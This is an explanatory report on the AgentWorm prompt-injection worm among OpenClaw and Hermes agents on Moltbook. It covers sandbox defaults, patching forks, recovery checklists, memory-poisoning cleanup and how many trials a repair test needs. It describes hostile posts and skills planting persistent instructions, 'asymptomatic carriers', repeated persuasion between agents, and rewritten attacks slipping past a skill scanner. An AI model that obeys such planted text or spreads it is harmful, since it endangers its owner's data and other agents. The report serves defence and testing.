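OpenClaw 2.0 was an opportunity to change the defaults. The work began as an attempt to simplify installation and grew into what the project's announcement calls by far the largest update in OpenClaw's history, with more than 16,000 proposed code changes from 933 contributors. The sandbox stayed off by default, and OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* adds that commands run on the owner's computer without approval prompts unless the owner changes the settings.

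The maintainers' reason is that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for "one trusted operator". Steinberger argues that most security hardening takes features away from everyone to protect against threats that arise when several people share an agent, which most owners never do. He also complains that many security reports describe intended behaviour, such as an agent running commands, as a flaw. Of the 109 reports filed as critical by 30 April, the maintainers had closed 95 as invalid.

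The sandbox would make OpenClaw harder for new users to use. By default, tools inside it have no internet connection and cannot change most of the sandbox's system files. Someone trying OpenClaw for the first time might see a download fail and conclude that the program was broken. The owner may also have to install Docker or similar software before using the sandbox.

But the argument about a single trusted operator applies poorly once an agent joins Moltbook. Steinberger writes that if an owner shares an agent with people they don't trust, "they share its tool access", and he advises groups to use separate agents and credentials and to turn on the sandbox. Strangers on Moltbook can't log in to an agent, but their posts reach a model that can use the agent's tools. An agent that reads those posts should have the protections he recommends for groups, even if only one person owns it.

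Zhang and colleagues want OpenClaw to enable the sandbox by default and let owners turn it off. The maintainers might more easily accept a narrower rule that keeps the current default for private use but requires a sandbox before an agent connects to a platform where strangers post.

OpenClaw 2.0 already has a comparable rule for exposed gateways. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the installer stops if the new installation would be reachable over a network without authentication. A rule for open platforms would be harder to enforce, because an agent joins Moltbook by reading a text file, and the runtime may not detect that the agent has joined a platform.

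### Copies, variants and other programs

Improving the default settings also doesn't help people who have copied older ones. Zhang and colleagues examined 393 persona templates from two popular collections and found no security rules in 216 of them. The rest mostly had rules about privacy or topics to refuse. They report in one place that none of the templates told an agent to protect its own configuration from other agents' requests, and in another that fewer than five did. An owner who copies a template gets a separate file, which doesn't change if the template's author later adds such a rule.

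Companies such as Tencent and Z.ai have also announced services based on OpenClaw. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that proprietary agents are often forks (separately developed copies) of open-source projects like OpenClaw, or take their design from them. A fork that copied the Control UI before 30 January would also have CVE-2026-25253, and its users would have to wait for the fork's developers to add the fix.

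On Android, such a wait can last months. Android's kernel, the core of the operating system, is a variant of Linux, so a fix for Linux has to pass through Google's version before it reaches phones. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked fixes for flaws that the researchers had shown to be exploitable. Even among the 201 cases in which a fix reached a version of Android's kernel, 39% took more than 30 days. All eight fixes that the study followed to particular devices took more than 60 days, and four took more than 180.

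A hosted service built on OpenClaw could get fixes installed much faster, because the company that runs it can update every customer's agent at once. If people install a fork on their own computers, each of them has to install the fix, as with OpenClaw itself, and the fix also takes longer to become available.

Software written separately doesn't inherit OpenClaw's coding mistakes, but it may share the design that makes prompt injection work. Like OpenClaw, Hermes Agent puts workspace files and outside text into one context window, lets the model choose which tools to use, and accepts skills from ClawHub. The adapted AgentWorm succeeded against Hermes Agent in 57% of trials, with rates from 50% to 65% depending on the harmful action.

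The test is good evidence that the attack can work on a second program, but it can't reliably show how often it would, because it used only one, easily infected model. An infection on Hermes would be worse than one on OpenClaw in one respect, because Hermes keeps one persona file for the whole computer and a hostile change to it affects every session there.

Even a complete fix to OpenClaw's design would therefore leave Hermes as vulnerable as before. To protect the OpenClaw and Hermes agents that visit it, Moltbook would need each developer to fix its own program and each owner to install the fix.

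### Who could act on every agent at once

In an emergency, waiting for owners to install a fix may take too long. A few organisations could act on many agents without the owners' help, though none could reach every agent.

The platform operator could close the feed, as Moltbook did for about 44 hours in February after the database breach. Closing it works immediately for every visiting agent, whatever software or model the agent uses, and Meta could do it today without anyone's help. But an agent that has already saved hostile instructions can keep following them on its owner's computer and pass them to other agents through group chats or other sites.

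**Model providers** could refuse to answer requests from compromised agents. Since an agent's runtime can't choose its next step without a model, this would stop the agent everywhere, including on sites that Meta doesn't control. The provider would have to identify compromised agents from the text they send, or cut off all OpenClaw agents and interrupt much legitimate work. An owner who hadn't noticed the problem might also switch to another provider, and the saved instructions would take effect again.

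This method is weakest where owners run downloadable models on their own hardware, because no provider handles the requests, and a provider can't take back copies of a model it has released. Nemotron-3-Super, one of the five models in the AgentWorm tests, can be downloaded. Large models need expensive computers, so many owners probably rent access to them from a hosting company, which could still cut those owners off.

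Governments can restrict who uses the software. In March 2026, the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, including on office computers. It cited risks such as data leaks and unauthorised deletion. These organisations hold sensitive data, and the restriction is easier to enforce than a rule for individuals because they can give orders to their staff.

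Under China's restriction, private owners could still use OpenClaw, and several local governments announced support for businesses built on it in the same period. Such a restriction keeps agents away from important systems for a long time, but it is too slow and too narrow to stop an attack that spreads within hours.

**OpenClaw's maintainers** are the only ones in this list who could fix the software itself, but they can't do it remotely. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that OpenClaw has no central switch to turn agents off and no way to patch them all at once.

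### Forced updates

The maintainers could give themselves that power by making updates compulsory. The cryptocurrency Zcash comes close to this. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* describes how old Zcash releases expire when the network upgrades, so anyone who wants to stay on the network has to install a new one. If OpenClaw had worked this way, owners could not have kept running a version with CVE-2026-25253 past that version's expiry date.

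Compulsory updates would help most during a worm outbreak. An update could patch the exploited vulnerability on nearly all OpenClaw agents within a day or so, whereas owners installing it on their own might take months.

But whoever controls such a system can run new software on every machine that uses it. Matsuoka points out that an attack can reach a whole population of agents through a shared distributor, without spreading from one agent to another. A model might refuse the instructions that Moltbook's skill downloads, but a software update doesn't pass through a model, so a malicious one would work on every machine that installed it.

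OpenClaw has taken some precautions with its releases. Steinberger used to publish them alone, but now a second employee of the foundation takes part, and each release has to pass automated checks. Spreading installations over time also limits the damage from a malicious release. Under the sample settings in the April documentation, machines wait six hours after a release and then install it at different times over the next 12. If the installations were evenly spaced and someone noticed a malicious release an hour after the first installation, about 8% of the machines would already have it.

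The same delay leaves machines vulnerable to a flaw for up to 18 hours after its fix is public. The maintainers could shorten the delay for emergency fixes, but then a malicious or faulty release labelled as an emergency would also spread faster.

The best compromise for software on people's own computers is probably to turn on automatic updates by default and let owners turn them off. This would reach the many owners who never look at the settings, while those who depend on a particular version could keep it. Moltbook could then refuse agents that report a version with a serious known flaw. Their owners would lose access to the site until they updated, but could still use the agents for everything else.

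## Cleaning up compromised agents and checking the repair

An update replaces OpenClaw's program code but keeps the agent's workspace files, memory and skills, because owners need them. If the agent saved hostile instructions before the update, the new version loads those too.

### What survives a restart

Zhang and colleagues, who built AgentWorm, checked whether infected agents would recover by themselves. They ran 90 trials with five restarts each, ten trials for each combination of route and harmful action. After the fifth restart, the planted text was still in the agent's operating rules in all 90 trials.

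Infected agents carried out the harmful action less regularly. They did so after 90% of restarts when infected through a skill, 82% when infected through a web page, and 78% when infected through a direct message. If an owner restarts an agent once and sees nothing wrong, that is therefore little evidence that the agent is clean.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "asymptomatic carriers" for agents that pass the worm on without carrying out the harmful action. An owner might create a carrier by deleting the worm's suspicious startup steps but overlooking the separate rule for spreading it. The infection would then show only in the agent's files and outgoing messages.

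Hostile text can also return from elsewhere.

| Where it remains | How it returns |
|---|---|
| Memory notes and session summaries | The agent reads them and may copy them into new notes |
| Installed skills | A skill can change workspace files that the owner has just cleaned |
| Scheduled jobs | The runtime starts them without a request |
| Backups | The owner restores them |
| Old posts and group chats | The agent reads them again after it reconnects |

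Telling an agent that a memory is wrong doesn't remove it. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes agents that accept a correction in conversation but later return to the earlier behavior, because the hostile memory is still in storage. Memory can also contain hostile text written after the original attack. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes memory updates that renew planted text, and poisoned procedures that influence the skills an agent develops later.

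### The recovery steps in order

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* checklist for suspected break-ins covers stopping the gateway, replacing keys and reviewing logs, but has no step for restoring workspace files or checking memory and skills. It therefore works better for recovering from a stolen gateway token than from a hostile post. A fuller recovery has seven steps.

1. **Disconnect the agent.** The owner has to stop the gateway, because closing the chat leaves the heartbeat running. If new posts appear under the agent's name while its computer is off, someone else has its key.

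2. **Preserve the logs.** Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, compared disk images taken before and after each action in a February version of OpenClaw. They found that it deletes logs older than 24 hours when it starts, so a restart can destroy the record of how the attack began. A log folder that goes back only a day is a sign that this has happened. OpenClaw's checklist makes the mistake easy, because it puts replacing keys, which sometimes requires a restart, before reviewing the logs. Newer versions keep session records in a database. OpenClaw's *Backups* warns that copying the database files while the gateway is running can produce a corrupt copy.

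3. **Revoke keys.** The owner should replace every key the agent could read, including its Moltbook key, and do so from another computer. Otherwise the compromised agent may read the new keys as well. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) warns that attackers may also add OAuth consents, which let a program use an online account without its password. These may keep working after a password change. Activity in the account after the change suggests that the owner missed one.

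4. **Restore files from a known clean copy.** The copy has to be older than the agent's first contact with the hostile text. The session record can help date that contact, because it includes the edits the agent made with its file tools, but it misses changes made by a script. OpenClaw's *Backup* describes a command that verifies a backup archive, but an intact archive can still contain hostile instructions. Restoring only the workspace has the opposite problem, because session records, the memory index and standing intents are stored outside it. If the agent repeats a claim that appears in no workspace file, one of these may be the source.

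5. **Remove suspicious skills.** This comes after the restoration because an old workspace may bring a malicious skill back. OpenClaw gives a skill in the workspace priority over a centrally installed one with the same name. An owner can therefore install a clean copy while the agent continues to use the malicious one. In the version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, session records could show which folder each skill came from.

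6. **Update the software.** An update closes known flaws but may keep an attacker's changes to the settings, such as a tool left permanently approved. Comparing the current settings with OpenClaw's automatic backups of earlier ones can reveal such changes. The owner should also check the version number of the running gateway, since an old process may continue after the new files are in place.

7. **Reconnect with fewer permissions.** Microsoft recommends dedicated accounts that hold no sensitive data. The hostile post may still be on Moltbook, and other infected agents may still be in the same group chat. If the planted text reappears after the first few heartbeats, the agent has probably picked it up again. The owner should compare the workspace with the clean copy after each of those visits, before giving the agent more access.

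If the agent ran a hostile program, cleaning the agent's files isn't enough, because the program may have changed other parts of the computer. Microsoft advises owners to rebuild the installation as soon as they notice unusual behaviour, and to run OpenClaw on a separate machine that they are willing to erase. This is sound advice for an agent on Moltbook, because the owner may never learn everything the agent read.

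### Wiping memory or searching it

Wiping a compromised agent's memory removes hostile notes without the owner having to find them, but it also removes the owner's saved preferences and unfinished work. Searching for hostile notes and deleting only those keeps more of the memory, but can miss a hostile note or delete a useful one.

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could remove hostile memories and keep the ones they needed. The researchers planted hostile memories in OpenClaw and Hermes agents, using four memory systems and three models, then asked the agents to repair their memory without telling them which text was hostile. When planting had succeeded, the agents removed or neutralised the hostile memory in 86.3% of cases on average. They kept all the memories they needed in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%.

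When a cleanup failed, it was therefore usually because the agent deleted too much. An owner who checks only whether the hostile text is gone would count many of these damaged memories as successful repairs. The results also depend on the agent doing the cleaning. An owner with a dated clean copy can instead compare the files line by line.

*memorywire* (2026) describes a score that penalises both errors. If *E* is the share of hostile entries removed, *U* the share of useful information kept and *R* the resistance to hostile entries coming back, the score is

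2*EU* / (*E* + *U*) × *R*.

Doing nothing scores zero because *E* is zero, and wiping everything scores zero because *U* is zero. A method with values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 scores about 0.65. In a test with 30 hostile entries, detectors that looked for leaked secrets and injection phrases scored only 0.036, because the entries looked like ordinary facts. Every automatic method that preserved useful memories failed on hostile instructions embedded in genuine entries. *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review.

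Marking a false memory as outdated is risky too, because agents may still act on it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement. Two systems, one of them with a changed setting, returned the revoked policy and ranked it above the current one. Agents then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts lowered this rate only to 37.2%, because the text didn't show which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked records before the model saw them lowered it to zero.

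*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes DREAM, a method that makes agents selectively forget poisoned memories without constant auditing. The paper reports a good balance between security and usefulness, but an agent's owner would still need to check whether a forgotten instruction could return.

An agent used only on Moltbook has little worth keeping, so wiping it is usually the better choice. The owner of a long-serving personal assistant can restore a copy from before the attack and add later notes back by hand. Reading a few weeks of notes takes time, but far less than examining the entire memory.

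### Tracking where stored text came from

Cleaning would be easier if every memory had a reliable record of its origin. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent wrote each memory, how it arrived and every later change. An investigator can then isolate everything a compromised agent wrote. On Moltbook, the record would also have to identify the post each memory came from, because the same agent writes both useful notes and polluted ones.

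An agent's own summary can break this link. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rewrites a hostile web page as a note in its own words. When the owner asks about backups weeks later, the agent follows the note and sends out private data. The paper proposes that the note inherit the page's low authority, however often the agent rewrites the note. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that this design reduced attack success to 0%.

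*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) applies a similar limit to trust scores. A system that judges only the content may trust a confident false statement. The paper proposes using the lower of the source's score and the content's score, so good writing can't raise a claim from an unknown source above that source's score.

Zha and Wang combine origin labels with restrictions that the runtime enforces:

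- The agent can't change the files that contain its identity and core rules.
- New notes go into a separate store, and the runtime admits only short, structured entries to trusted memory.
- The runtime won't load a file containing untrusted text while the agent can take high-risk actions.
- After the agent reads outside text, the runtime blocks such actions or requires a check, and the model can't remove the label itself.

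In their tests on one agent program, these restrictions blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They don't report the number of trials or how much the restrictions slowed the agent. The restrictions could slow agents on Moltbook a lot, because sending a message counts as a high-risk action. An agent that had just read a post would need approval, or another outside check, before replying to it.

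Before installing such a system on a compromised agent, the owner has to restore the agent's files. Otherwise, declaring the current files trusted makes the hostile instructions trusted too. Origin labels also cannot catch every bad memory. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the dangerous policy came from the agent's own organisation, so a check of its source would have passed it.

### How many clean trials are enough

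The owner or developer can test a repair by exposing a copy of the agent to the attack again. A single harmless result is weak evidence that the repair worked because, as Gruber and Hilgert point out, an agent given identical inputs may not take the same actions or leave the same traces.

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and for large *n* it is about 3/*n*.

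| Clean trials in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one attack succeeds, the tester has to count it, and showing a success rate below 1% then takes about 475 trials in total. If the tester changes the defence in response, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

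The trials also have to be independent. Zhang and colleagues reset the whole environment before each AgentWorm trial so that text saved in one couldn't affect the next. Even then, 300 trials of one hostile post show only how the agent handles that post. A tester needs to try many different posts to learn how the agent handles new ones.

A broken test can also show zero successful attacks. Hermes Agent refuses to fetch pages from local network addresses, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't test AgentWorm's web-page route on it in their laboratory. If they had counted those failures, Hermes would have seemed immune to a route they had never tested. Running the same attack on an unrepaired copy of the agent guards against this mistake, because the attack should still work there.

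Some repairs need far fewer trials because testing them doesn't depend on whether a model follows the attack's instructions. The sandbox stopped AgentWorm in all 180 trials, which by itself shows only that the attack's success rate is below about 1.7%. But the sandbox discards changes to workspace files, so a tester can check that directly by changing a file inside the sandbox, ending the session and seeing whether the original file changed.

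### Why single attempts mislead

In AgentWorm's main experiment, the infected agent could try up to three times to persuade another agent to save its instructions. Zhang and colleagues also recorded how often the first attempt led to a complete infection.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
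| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

A single-attempt test would have made Kimi-K2.5 look almost twice as resistant as it was. It would also have put DeepSeek-V3.2 only six percentage points above GLM-5, although the gap was 22 points after three attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that repeating the request could be enough, even without a better argument.

Each trial should therefore include as many attempts as a real attacker could make. If the attacker gets three attempts, 300 clean attempts make only 100 clean trials, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 1%. On Moltbook, where an attacker can post for months, no test can cover every possible attempt, so the tester should report how many attempts each trial allowed.

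The tester should also record three results separately: whether the agent saved the instructions, whether it carried out the action, and whether it passed the instructions on. With commands blocked, AgentWorm's combined success rate was zero, so a tester who used only that rate would have approved a network full of agents still carrying the instructions.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the particular combination of model, runtime, memory system and settings tested. Chen and colleagues' results show how much each part can matter. The table gives the share of poisoned cases in which the agent removed the hostile memory and kept everything it needed. A-MEM is a separate memory system that can replace the built-in one.

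| Memory system | Model | On OpenClaw | On Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46% | 37% |
| Built-in | MiniMax-M3 | 70% | 47% |
| Built-in | GPT-5.5 | 88% | 51% |
| A-MEM | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88% | 21% |
| A-MEM | MiniMax-M3 | 89% | 49% |
| A-MEM | GPT-5.5 | 93% | 24% |

A-MEM made repair more successful with all three models on OpenClaw but much less successful with two of them on Hermes. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per combination, so small differences may be due to chance. The drop from 93% to 24% for the same model and memory system is too large to attribute to chance.

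A small change to settings can also make an agent unsafe. Shen and colleagues changed one setting in the memory system mem0 and left its data alone. Of 81 combinations of model and scenario, 39 went from safe to unsafe, and none went the other way. Restoring permissions needs care too, because an agent carrying AgentWorm may start running the worm's harmful action once its owner lets it run commands again.

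A new or updated skill is another reason to repeat the test. Moltbook's own skill can download new instructions between the test and the agent's next visit, so the tester should save the exact version tested and compare it with the one the agent later uses.

Repeating the old attack isn't enough to test a repair that attackers have had time to study. Rewritten versions of AgentWorm's actions got past Hermes's skill scanner, but a tester who ran only the original actions 300 times could have reported a success rate below 1%. Some testers should therefore know exactly how the defence works and be free to change their attacks after each failure.
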